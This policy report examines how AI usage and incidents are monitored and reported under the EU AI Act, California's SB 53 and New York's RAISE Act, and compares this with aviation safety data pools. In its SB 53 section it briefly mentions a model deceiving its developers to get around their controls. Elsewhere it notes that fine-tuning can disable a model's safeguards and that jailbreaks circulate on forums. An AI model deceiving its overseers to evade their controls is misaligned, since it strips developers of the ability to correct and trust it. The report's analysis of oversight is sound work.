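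Deployers do not have to give the provider enough information to meet its own monitoring duty, but the provider can get the rest in other ways. If it runs the tool on its own servers, it already has many of the records. It can also write monitoring steps into the instructions, which deployers have to follow, or require data in its contracts. A small provider with large customers may find that difficult.

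Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out a similar gap further up the chain, where a provider that calls a model through an API typically can't get the host's logs. The provider has to keep the logs it controls, but those may not show what happened inside the hosted service.

The Commission has to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The original Act would have made the template binding, but the 2026 amendment made it voluntary so that providers would have more flexibility. The template could help providers decide which data to ask deployers for, but it can't oblige deployers to send the data.

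### Reporting a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (reproduced in Springlex, 2024).

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report the incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the product, in the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely. It has at most 15 days in most cases, 10 days after a death, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of the law. It can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and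 it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

The time limits start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. On one reading, the deployer's knowledge counts only when the deployer has to file the report itself because it can't reach the provider. On a stricter reading, the deployer's knowledge always starts the clock, so if an employer discovers an incident on 1 March and tells the software firm on 11 March, the firm has 5 of its 15 days left. On either reading, the firm depends on the employer to recognise the incident and connect it with the tool.

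When the same company or corporate group makes both an AI system and its general-purpose model, the provider usually reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, instead of a national authority. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) introduced this rule, with exceptions that include regulated products and some systems that financial institutions provide.

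The methotrexate overdose would probably not lead to a report under Article 73. If the drafting tool is a medical device, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights law, and the overdose would come under the rules for medical devices. If the tool is not a medical device, it may not be high-risk, because drafting medical letters is not one of the purposes the Act lists. Schnurr notes that a general EU product-safety law still requires providers of any AI system to tell the authorities if they have reason to believe that it presents a risk, but the software firm would first have to hear about the overdose.

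### What suppliers owe the provider

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. If a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must give the new provider documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one.

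The Digital Omnibus strengthened these rules. It added AI models to the list of supplies that need a written agreement and introduced fines for breaching the cooperation duties. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies.

However, this information mostly goes from the developer to the application builder. For example, Anthropic might have to tell the software firm about known weaknesses in Claude, but Article 25 does not require the firm to tell Anthropic how often doctors correct the drafts. Schnurr also notes that Article 73 creates no general duty for companies in the chain to help each other investigate an incident. A supplier has to help only as far as Article 25 requires.

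Even passing information down from suppliers to the system's provider is hard to arrange. The provider may not know who all its suppliers are, and a supplier may not know that its product is part of a high-risk system. For example, an agent can call a web search service while it is working, even if the agent's provider and the search company have never signed an agreement.

Schnurr recommends that companies pass information along their existing contracts, so that the software firm would ask AWS, and AWS would ask Anthropic. He also argues that a supplier should have duties under Article 25 only if it has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. This is practical for cloud services, but it would excuse the developer of a downloaded model in most cases, even though general-purpose models under open-source licences are expressly not exempt from the Act's duty to make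 agreements. Schnurr's research project received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others. Such large suppliers could benefit from a narrow reading of Article 25, although he states in the paper that the views are his own.

### When the duties apply

The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus postponed many of the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need were not ready.

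| Duties | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Articles 53 and 55, on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The same, for models already on the market by then | 2 August 2027 |
| Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Articles 25 and 26, for systems with a listed purpose | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 25 and 26, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

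The dates for Articles 72 and 73 are misleading because the amendment left them unchanged but postponed the article that defines which systems are high-risk. Until that definition applies, it is unclear which systems the monitoring and reporting duties could cover. The most sensible reading is that the duties will start to have practical effect in December 2027, three months after the Commission's guidance is due.

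If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. The provider can keep selling copies of the unchanged design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A CV-screening tool launched in 2026 could therefore remain exempt for years, as long as only private employers use it. Providers often replace the language model inside such a tool, so whether that counts as a significant change could become an important question.

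### General-purpose models

Article 53 separately requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties don't require the developer to collect any usage data.

The developer doesn't have to provide the first two items if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights, architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption doesn't cover a model with "systemic risk", meaning one capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although the developer can contest the presumption.

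Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, whether or not people can download them. The developer must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has published a reporting template and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission could not fine developers for breaking these rules until 2 August 2026.

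The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) explains how a developer can meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, but most of the developers concerned have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Its chapter on safety and security asks them to monitor their models after release and lists methods they can use. Several of these work without access to users' prompts:

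- The developer can collect feedback from users and offer them forms or anonymous channels for reporting incidents.
- It can search software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of how people use the model.
- It can pay people who find flaws, and support outside research on the model's risks.
- It can use watermarks and similar techniques to recognise the model's outputs.

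The Code also asks developers to look for incidents in police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to tell companies that use or modify the model how to report incidents. Deadlines for the first report range from 2 to 15 days after the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

These steps are reasonable, and may be close to the best available for a downloaded model. A search of public forums could find a jailbreak that people are sharing, but not a bank that quietly refuses loans to people who should get them. The developer can't see how others use downloaded copies, so its duty to keep track of incidents in practice covers only those that someone reports to it or that become public.

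### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original model, a threshold that Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses. The new provider's duties cover only its modification.

A common estimate of the computing power needed for training is

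operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. This takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk. If a bank then fine-tunes all the parameters on 100 million tokens of its own documents, it uses about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. To become the provider of a new model, the bank would have to use a third of the original training compute, or 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is roughly 67,000 times as many.

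Very few companies that fine-tune a model will use enough computing power to reach the threshold. That spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor guide to risk, because fine-tuning a model to disable its safeguards can take very little computing power. In that case, the original developer would remain the only provider of the general-purpose model, although it may not know that the altered version exists.

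### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

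The law requires developers to report only a few kinds of event. One is death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, or by someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to its weights. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

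New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours. In the version the legislature passed in 2025, the period started when the developer learned of an incident, or of facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had happened. Governor Kathy Hochul's office said the version she agreed with lawmakers that December allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A reasonable belief is the stricter standard, because a developer could form one well before it finished investigating.

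| Rule | What triggers a report | Who must know | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law | The system's provider or, where applicable, the deployer | 2 to 15 days |
| Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | Similar harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach | The model's developer | 2 to 15 days |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The model's developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
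| RAISE Act | A similar incident | The model's developer | 72 hours |

Under both state laws, a developer does not have to report an incident it has no way of knowing about. If criminals use a downloaded model to attack a power grid and investigators never identify the model, the reporting period does not start. SB 53 reduces the problem slightly by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. These developers can face a penalty if they don't follow their own procedure. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. But neither state requires a company that uses a model to tell the developer when something goes wrong.

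### Records that regulators demand

A regulator can also demand records in a particular case. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they test and monitor the chatbots for harm, particularly to children and teenagers, and how they use personal information from conversations. The FTC used its existing powers, without a law requiring AI companies to report incidents.

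The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office comparable powers over certain systems, chiefly those whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Office can enter a company's offices, copy its records, and order it to explain its system and keep any data needed for an investigation. An order to keep data is especially useful where a company would otherwise delete prompts after 30 days.

Such a demand can uncover incidents a company knows about but hasn't disclosed. It can't recover prompts that the host deleted or never stored. The regulator also has to know which company to ask. If the FTC wanted to know how people use downloaded copies of gpt-oss, OpenAI could hand over every document it has without answering most of the question.

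### A bank's modified model

Suppose a bank in the EU downloads the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, fine-tunes it on old loan files and runs it on its own servers. In January 2028, the bank starts using the system to assess loan applicants. In March, the bank's internal auditors find that the system gives lower scores to applicants with foreign-sounding names, and that the bank has wrongly refused 300 of them.

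Assessing creditworthiness is one of the purposes on the Act's list, so the system is high-risk. The bank built it and put it into service under its own name, which makes the bank both provider and deployer. Article 26 requires the deployer to tell the provider first, which here means one department of the bank telling another.

Discrimination of this kind probably breaches EU law that protects fundamental rights, so it counts as a serious incident. The main steps are then as follows:

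1. The bank reports the incident to the national financial supervisor, which is normally the market surveillance authority for banks. It has at most 15 days from becoming aware of it.
2. The supervisor informs the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, notifies the European Commission and takes appropriate measures within seven days.
3. The bank investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the system.

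A bank that follows the EU's internal governance rules for financial institutions automatically meets the deployer's duty to monitor, and it keeps its logs with its other financial records. Where other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties on a bank, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. The bank would still have to report discrimination here, because discrimination is such a breach.

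The bank has no express duty to tell the model's developer about the incident, and it may prefer not to, since a report could reveal how it makes lending decisions. If the developer learns of the incident and its model was involved, it has to report to the AI Office, because the Act presumes that a model of this size has systemic risk. The developer of a smaller model would not have this duty.

| From | To | Is there a duty to report? |
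|---|---|---|
| Bank | Financial supervisor | Yes, within 15 days |
| Supervisor | European Commission and fundamental-rights bodies | Yes |
| Bank | Model's developer | No express duty |
| Developer | AI Office | Yes, if the model has systemic risk and the developer learns of its involvement |
| Bank | California or New York | No; neither law covers this kind of harm |

Formally, Article 25 also requires the developer to have a written agreement with the bank, because the exemption for open-source suppliers does not cover general-purpose models. But the bank downloaded the weights without contacting anyone, and the developer can't sign an agreement with a customer it doesn't know about. On Schnurr's reading, the duty would arise only if the two had a direct contract about the credit system.

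If the bank had bought the finished system from a software firm, the firm would be the provider. The bank would have to inform the firm immediately, then the supervisor, and the firm would have to file the report under Article 73. The firm would have no express duty to pass the information on to the developer either.

To find out whether its fine-tuning caused the problem, the bank can give the original model the same applications. If the original model also marks down foreign-sounding names, other lenders that use it may be refusing people for the same reason. The bank doesn't have to warn them. The developer might be able to reach some of them but may never hear about the test.

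## Whether anyone can assemble a picture of all use

No organisation collects findings like the bank's from every lender that uses the same model. By contrast, an airline that notices something odd in its own flights can check whether other airlines see the same thing, because many of them send their data to a shared pool.

### How airlines pool flight data

In October 2007 the FAA and the US aviation industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Seven airlines signed up that year, according to ASIAS's *About*, though MITRE, the non-profit that has run the programme since it began, says four initially agreed to share data. By the programme's 15th year, 46 airlines accounting for over 99% of US airline operations were contributing, according to MITRE's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*. Helicopter and business jet operators,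 manufacturers and others have joined since, and ASIAS counted more than 275 participants in 2025.

An airline sends MITRE its flight data and its staff's safety reports. MITRE removes identifying details, such as names, and combines the data with radar tracks, weather records and air traffic procedures. In 2015 the participants agreed to let MITRE match these sources flight by flight, so an analyst can read a pilot's report alongside the recording of the same flight. Each airline still owns its data, and no other participant can access it. In return, the airline can compare its figures with an average for the others.

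One ASIAS study examined why pilots were receiving warnings about high ground when their aircraft were in no danger. Such false alerts could teach pilots to ignore real ones. MITRE's analysts combined several sources to work out what was setting them off, and an industry safety team adopted three measures in response.

Under the programme's principles, participants may use the data only to find and reduce safety problems that affect the whole system, never to punish anyone. *Introduction to Data4Safety (D4S)* (Kinders, 2025) describes similar rules for the European pool, which EASA leads. Those rules forbid commercial uses and "targeted oversight on a given organisation or individual". The pool's members include airlines, national authorities, Airbus, Boeing, and associations of pilots and air traffic controllers.

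IATA runs a worldwide pool of flight data, the Flight Data eXchange. Airlines upload raw recordings, and IATA checks them against the same list of events. An airline can compare itself with others that fly similar aircraft in the same region or use the same airport. IATA's *Flight Data eXchange (FDX)* explains that IATA processes only a statistical sample of the flights and sets broad limits because airlines' procedures differ, so the pool can't replace an airline's own monitoring.

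| | ASIAS | Flight Data eXchange | Data4Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contributors | US airlines and other operators, the FAA | Airlines worldwide | European airlines, authorities and air traffic services |
| Who holds the data | MITRE | IATA | A contractor chosen by EASA |
| What members see of each other | Combined figures | Combined figures | Combined figures |
| Size | 46 airlines (2022) | 15 million flights by 7,500 aircraft (December 2023) | 14 airlines (March 2025) |

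The figure for the Flight Data eXchange comes from IATA (2023). IATA's wider data programme, which includes incident reports, covered over 8 million flights in 2024, according to Walsh (2025), then IATA's director general. That is about a fifth of the 40.6 million flights he counted worldwide. Kinders expected the European airlines to bring in about 1,935 aircraft, or 29% of the commercial fleet in EASA's member states. EASA planned to move Data4Safety from development to full operation in 2026.

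Pooled data can give early warning. AviationPros' *IATA Outlines Top Safety Priorities for Global Aviation* describes how IATA's data revealed a rise in collision-avoidance alerts at a Latin American airport before an incident occurred. But somebody has to analyse the data and act. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing the helicopter's crew and all 64 people on the airliner. The NTSB (2026), the US accident investigator, criticised the FAA and the Army for a lack of proactive data sharing and safety analysis. FedScoop reports that the FAA had several opportunities to identify the risk, and that the Army had no flight data monitoring programme for its helicopters. Near-complete data from airlines could not make up for the lack of analysis and of monitoring on Army helicopters.

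### What each candidate could see in AI

An AI pool would need an organisation to run it and contributors with useful records. The table compares six candidates by whether they can see how much people use a model, what they use it for, which version they use, and what happens as a result. Entries with a dagger (†) are inferences from how these organisations work. The others follow from the contracts, documentation and studies described earlier.

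| | Volume | Purpose | Model version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | On its own service, and on some clouds | Inferred from text it may analyse | On its own service | Only if someone reports it |
| Cloud company | Requests to models it hosts; on rented servers, only machine time† | Little, since its terms may limit analysis to abuse | For models it hosts | Only if someone reports it† |
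| Routing service | Tokens that pass through it | Broad categories, from a small sample of customers who agree | Yes | No† |
| Model hub | Downloads, not use | No† | The release downloaded, and its parent if declared | No† |
| Device vendor | Calls to its built-in model | Very little, except from users who opt in | Yes | Complaints and voluntary feedback |
| Government | What it requests or surveys† | What it requests or surveys† | If a report names it† | Serious incidents, plus health and employment statistics† |

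Cloud companies are the best source of data on the volume of use, because each of the largest hosts models from several developers. They often don't know what the requests are for, though. Governments are the best source of data on outcomes. They collect statistics on hospital admissions and unemployment whether or not anyone suspects that AI played a part, but those statistics don't normally record which patients had a letter drafted by a model.

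Combining the sources would fill some of the gaps, but it would count some requests twice. Suppose a routing service reports 10 million requests and a cloud company reports 50 million. If the router sent 8 million of its requests to that cloud, the correct total is 52 million, not 60 million. An outsider can't make this correction unless the two companies match their records.

ASIAS can match records because the airline and air traffic control both know a flight's number, date and route. A request to an AI model may get a different number from each company that handles it. The companies could attach a shared identifier to each request, but this would also make it easier to trace what a particular person asked. Stein and colleagues suggest a narrower version for AI agents, with identifiers that would show people when they are dealing with an agent and which developer is accountable for it.

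### What developers have learned about their own users

Developers can study the text on their own services in more detail than anyone else, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published large studies of it.

Anthropic's system is called Clio. Tamkin and colleagues described it in *Clio* in December 2024. It lets analysts look for patterns without reading individual conversations:

1. Claude reads each conversation and summarises features such as the topic and the user's request.
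2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries.
3. Claude gives each group a title and description that leave out personal details. The system discards groups that come from too few users.
4. Claude arranges the groups into broader categories, which analysts can browse.

In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right topics 94% of the time. The researchers then ran it on a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans. The largest category, at over 10%, was developing web and mobile applications. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. The individual conversations looked harmless, but many accounts were using prompts with the same structure, a pattern that monitoring each customer separately would miss.

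Anthropic used Clio for its Economic Index, which matches conversations to the work tasks in a US government database of occupations. The first report, in February 2025, drew on more than four million conversations from the free and Pro plans. About 37% of them concerned computing and mathematical tasks. The sample excluded Claude's business plans and everything that companies sent through the API.

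In September 2025 Anthropic added a million records from its own API. In 77% of them, the customer had handed Claude a whole task, compared with about half of the conversations on Claude's website and apps. A study of consumers alone would have been misleading about how companies use the model. But the new sample covered only Anthropic's own API, so it would not include a software firm that calls Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

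OpenAI's study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, also appeared in September 2025. Chatterji and colleagues used automated classifiers on about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, after software had removed personal details. Practical guidance, information and writing made up almost 80% of use. By the end of the period, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work.

| Study | Sample | Main exclusions |
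|---|---|---|
| *Clio*, December 2024 | 1 million Claude conversations | Business plans, the API, other companies' clouds |
| Economic Index, February 2025 | Over 4 million Claude conversations | The same |
| Economic Index, September 2025 | 1 million Claude conversations and 1 million API records | Business plans, other companies' clouds |
| *How People Use ChatGPT*, September 2025 | About 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations | Business and education plans, the API, users under 18, people who had opted out of training |

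Samples of this size are very precise about the population they cover. Chatterji and colleagues found that about 4.2% of messages concerned computer programming. With a simple random sample of 1.1 million, the standard error of that figure would be

√(0.042 × 0.958 ÷ 1,100,000) ≈ 0.0002

or 0.02 percentage points. Yet Anthropic found that computing and mathematics made up 37% of conversations on its own service. The two categories differ somewhat, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than 30 points. Claude and ChatGPT have different users, so neither company's results can stand in for the other's, however many conversations it analyses. They tell us even less about people who run Qwen on their own machines.

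The studies provide little information about whether the answers were right. OpenAI used classifiers to judge from a user's next message whether the user seemed satisfied. That would catch some errors, but a doctor who hasn't noticed a wrong dose would still seem satisfied.

### Why incident databases can't give rates

Several public databases collect AI failures, including the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Stein and colleagues note that these databases draw on public channels, and that researchers have used them to classify the ways AI causes harm. A developer can search them for types of failure it hadn't thought to test for. But like any list of incidents, they don't record how much AI is used overall, so they can't show how often it fails.

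Airline accident counts, for example, are a poor guide to safety without the number of flights. IATA's *Annual Review 2026* lists six accidents for airlines in Asia-Pacific in 2025 and seven for airlines in Africa. But the rate was 0.91 accidents per million flights in Asia-Pacific and 7.86 in Africa, more than eight times as high.

Airline accidents are at least hard to hide. With AI, an unknown share of failures never reaches a database, so a second correction is necessary:

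failure rate = reports ÷ (tasks completed × share of failures reported)

In a made-up example, two products each have 20 reports in a database. Product A is popular and its users complain readily, while Product B has fewer users, who rarely notice or report a failure.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 20 | 20 |
| Tasks completed | 20 million | 1 million |
| Share of failures reported | 50% | 10% |
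| Actual failures | 40 | 200 |
| Failures per million tasks | 2 | 200 |

Product B is a hundred times as risky. The number of tasks explains a factor of 20, and reporting habits explain the remaining factor of five. If Product B's maker introduced a good complaints button, its reports could rise from 20 to 100 without any change in the product. A regulator that looked only at the database might then mistake better reporting for greater risk and investigate the company.

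Measuring use would remove the first of these errors. Addressing the second requires someone to check a sample of tasks for unreported failures. Airlines look for such failures automatically by comparing every recorded flight with set limits.

### What governments could ask for

Stein and colleagues propose that governments request specific figures from hosts and application builders, then link them to records of harm. They list the figures along with the drawbacks of each. Some of the more useful ones are:

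| Figure | Usual source | What it could show | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total volume of requests | Host | How fast use is growing | Too coarse to say much about risk |
| Volume by industry or region | Host | Heavy reliance on AI in a critical sector | May reveal business opportunities to competitors |
| Intended use, such as screening CVs | Application builder | Which uses regulators should examine first | The same |
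| Minutes of downtime a month | Host | Harm from outages as reliance grows | Customers already press hosts to avoid downtime |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | Usually the company itself | The scale of misuse | Rewards companies that detect less |

Under one proposal, regulators would start small. An official would ask for one figure, analyse the answers and decide whether it was worth collecting before asking for more. Britain has a precedent for this, as its Office for National Statistics receives combined data from payment companies. The Office can also compel businesses to answer its surveys under the Digital Economy Act 2017. Voluntary requests are quicker to arrange, but the companies with the most to hide can decline them.

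The link to incidents is the most valuable part of the proposal. If application builders reported how many job applicants each model had screened, a regulator could calculate the rate of discrimination complaints per applicant for each model and test the model with the highest rate first. The regulator still would not know that this model discriminated the most, because applicants may be more likely to complain about some employers than others.

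The suggested breakdown of requests by industry would be less informative than it looks, because a host would normally record the industry of its direct customer. The firm that makes the discharge-summary tool would probably count as a software company, and the hospitals that use it would not appear. To find out how heavily healthcare relies on a model, a government would have to ask the application builders too.

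The paper proposes these measures without testing them. It does not estimate the cost of collecting the figures or show that a government could combine them accurately.

### Proposals and pilots since 2025

Later efforts have mostly concerned incidents and threats. In February 2025 the OECD published a common format for incident reports, so that countries could compare them. The following month, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and other researchers, proposed a standard report for flaws in AI systems and a coordination centre that would report a flaw to every developer whose model might share it. Such a centre could have helped the bank with the faulty credit model by telling the original developer and other affected developers, even if the bank didn't know who they were.

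The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. That July, the US government's AI Action Plan called for a centre through which companies could exchange warnings about AI security threats. These arrangements could let companies warn each other about attacks, but as publicly described, neither involves pooling counts of ordinary use.

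California will go slightly further. From 2027, SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual anonymised summary of the critical safety incidents reported to it. But the law doesn't require developers to report how many tasks their models completed, so the summary won't show what share of tasks led to an incident.

NIST's workshops were not meant to fill this gap either. Rao and colleagues limited their work to monitoring an AI system and the components around it, and left out how models are adopted and spread. Many participants still asked for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring, and good estimates of use would make both more useful.

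A trial modelled on aviation could be fairly small. Ten firms that sell tools for drafting hospital letters could each send an independent body three monthly counts for every model version: letters drafted, letters in which a doctor changed a dose, and dosing errors found after signing. They would not have to share any prompts. The body would send each firm its own rates and the combined rates of the other nine. A firm whose doctors corrected doses three times as often as the average would have a reason to investigate. If all ten firms saw a rise after the same model update, they could report it to the developer, along with the number of letters it was based on.

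The main difficulty would be agreeing on which changes to count. A doctor may change a dose because it was wrong or because the patient's condition has changed. The firms would need a common definition, and hospitals would have to record the reason for each change. IATA avoids this problem by checking every airline's raw data for the same events itself. An AI pool could do this only if it held the letters.

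### Objections to a shared pool

Privacy is an obstacle mainly when the pool must include the text of conversations. Monthly totals reveal much less, although small totals can still identify someone. Whoever runs the pool can withhold small totals or add noise to them, as Google does with its analysis of recordings, but this hides some rare failures. For studies that need conversations, Stein and colleagues suggest asking users to donate them, or using software that analyses them without exposing the text.

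Governments might also use a safety pool for surveillance. A ministry that starts by collecting the number of requests about medicine could later ask who sent them. In aviation, an outside body, MITRE, holds the data, and rules restrict what anyone may do with them. This has worked well enough for 46 airlines to take part, but MITRE is not entirely separate from the state. The NBAA, a business aviation association, describes ASIAS as funded by the FAA and MITRE as an operator of research centres for the federal government. Pilots also have unions that can object if the rules change, while chatbot users have no equivalent. The better protection for chatbot users would be never to send names or text to the pool.

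A promise not to punish anyone makes it hard for a regulator to use the same data to fine a company that ignores a known danger. Pools therefore work best alongside compulsory incident reports, as they do in aviation. Stein and colleagues also warn that when governments have promised companies full confidentiality, commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety.

Companies will say, reasonably, that their volumes are trade secrets, because a breakdown by industry would show rivals where a developer is winning customers. Averages hide each airline's figures fairly well in a pool of 46, but there are only a few leading AI developers. If three companies of equal size pool their error rates and the average is 4 per 10,000, a company with a rate of 2 can work out that the other two average 5. With only two members, each could calculate the other's rate exactly. A pool of application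 builders or hospitals would have many more members, so it would be easier to keep anonymous.

Competition law raises a related problem, because rivals that exchange current data on sales or customers may find it easier to avoid competing. Until 2023, US antitrust agencies said in guidance that they would not normally challenge exchanges of price and cost data in healthcare if a third party managed the exchange and the data was over three months old. At least five providers also had to contribute to each figure, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. The agencies have withdrawn that guidance, but it suggests how to design a data pool that reduces the risk. A three-month delay would matter little for estimating yearly rates, but it would be a serious drawback for warning others about an attack in progress. Those warnings are better sent through a separate channel that carries no sales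 data.

The cost depends on what the pool collects. Hosts already count requests to bill for them, so totals should be cheap to provide. Classifying requests by purpose takes more computing, but a host could sample one in a thousand and still have a million examples from every billion requests. Checking outcomes is expensive because it takes the time of doctors or other specialists. Stein and colleagues cite evidence that monitoring paid for by industry can be of low quality. ASIAS and IATA's pool are both free to join and give airlines useful comparisons. AI companies may need a stronger incentive, such as a condition in public contracts.

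Some use has no host, and this objection to pooling records has no good answer. A pool can collect records only from organisations that have them and agree to share them. If hosts reported a 5% fall in requests for help with cyberattacks, the pool's figures would not show whether attackers had given up or moved to downloaded models.

### Samples, surveys and volunteer panels

A sample of tasks is enough to estimate how often something happens. IATA processes only a sample of the flights it receives data on, and pollsters estimate the opinions of whole countries by asking a few thousand people. If a use makes up 10% of all tasks, a random sample of about 3,500 tasks would be enough to estimate its share to within one percentage point, 19 times out of 20.

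Measuring rare failures requires far larger samples. As a rule of thumb, estimating a failure rate to within roughly 20% takes about 100 observed failures. For a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks, someone would have to check 10 million tasks. At a minute each, this would take 83 people a full working year. Software could pick out suspicious cases first, but only if it could recognise the failure.

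A bigger problem is that there is no list of all AI tasks from which to draw a random sample. Hosts could sample their own records, but that would again leave out private copies.

A survey can reach users however they get their models, because lists of people and businesses exist. The US Census Bureau already asks firms whether they use AI. A survey could also ask whether they run models on their own machines, and for what. The answers would give at least a rough idea of how much use has no outside host, which download counts and network scans can't provide. But employees may not know which model is inside a product, and they can't report errors they haven't noticed. People who use a model for fraud are also unlikely to disclose it.

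Volunteer panels can supply more detail. *WildChat* gathered about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations collected and published. Members of a broader panel could install software that records which models they use across all services, including models on their own computers. A panel of 10,000 members who each complete 20 tasks a day would cover 6 million tasks a month, so a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would appear about 60 times.

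Volunteers differ from other users, however, and Stein and colleagues point out that people's awareness of being observed biases the sample. Suppose 5% of users join a panel and 10% of their questions are medical. If the figure for everyone else is 20%, because people with sensitive questions prefer not to join, the true average is 19.5%. The estimate from the panel would be 10%, and recruiting more people of the same kind would not correct the error.

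For professional uses, a panel of deployers would probably work better than a panel of individuals. Public health agencies track influenza in a similar way, through a selected group of doctors' practices. A health ministry could choose 50 hospitals at random and pay each to keep its AI-drafted letters, the signed versions, the model names and any later corrections. If each hospital produced 200 letters a day, the panel would cover about 3.7 million letters a year, and a dosing error that occurs once in 100,000 letters would appear about 37 times.

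The hospitals would hold these records themselves, so the method would work whether a letter came from Claude on Bedrock or from a Llama derivative on the hospital's own servers. The ministry could estimate how often each common model gets a dose wrong and tell its developer. The method requires deployers that officials can find and that are willing to take part, so it would not cover criminals or most people who run a model at home.
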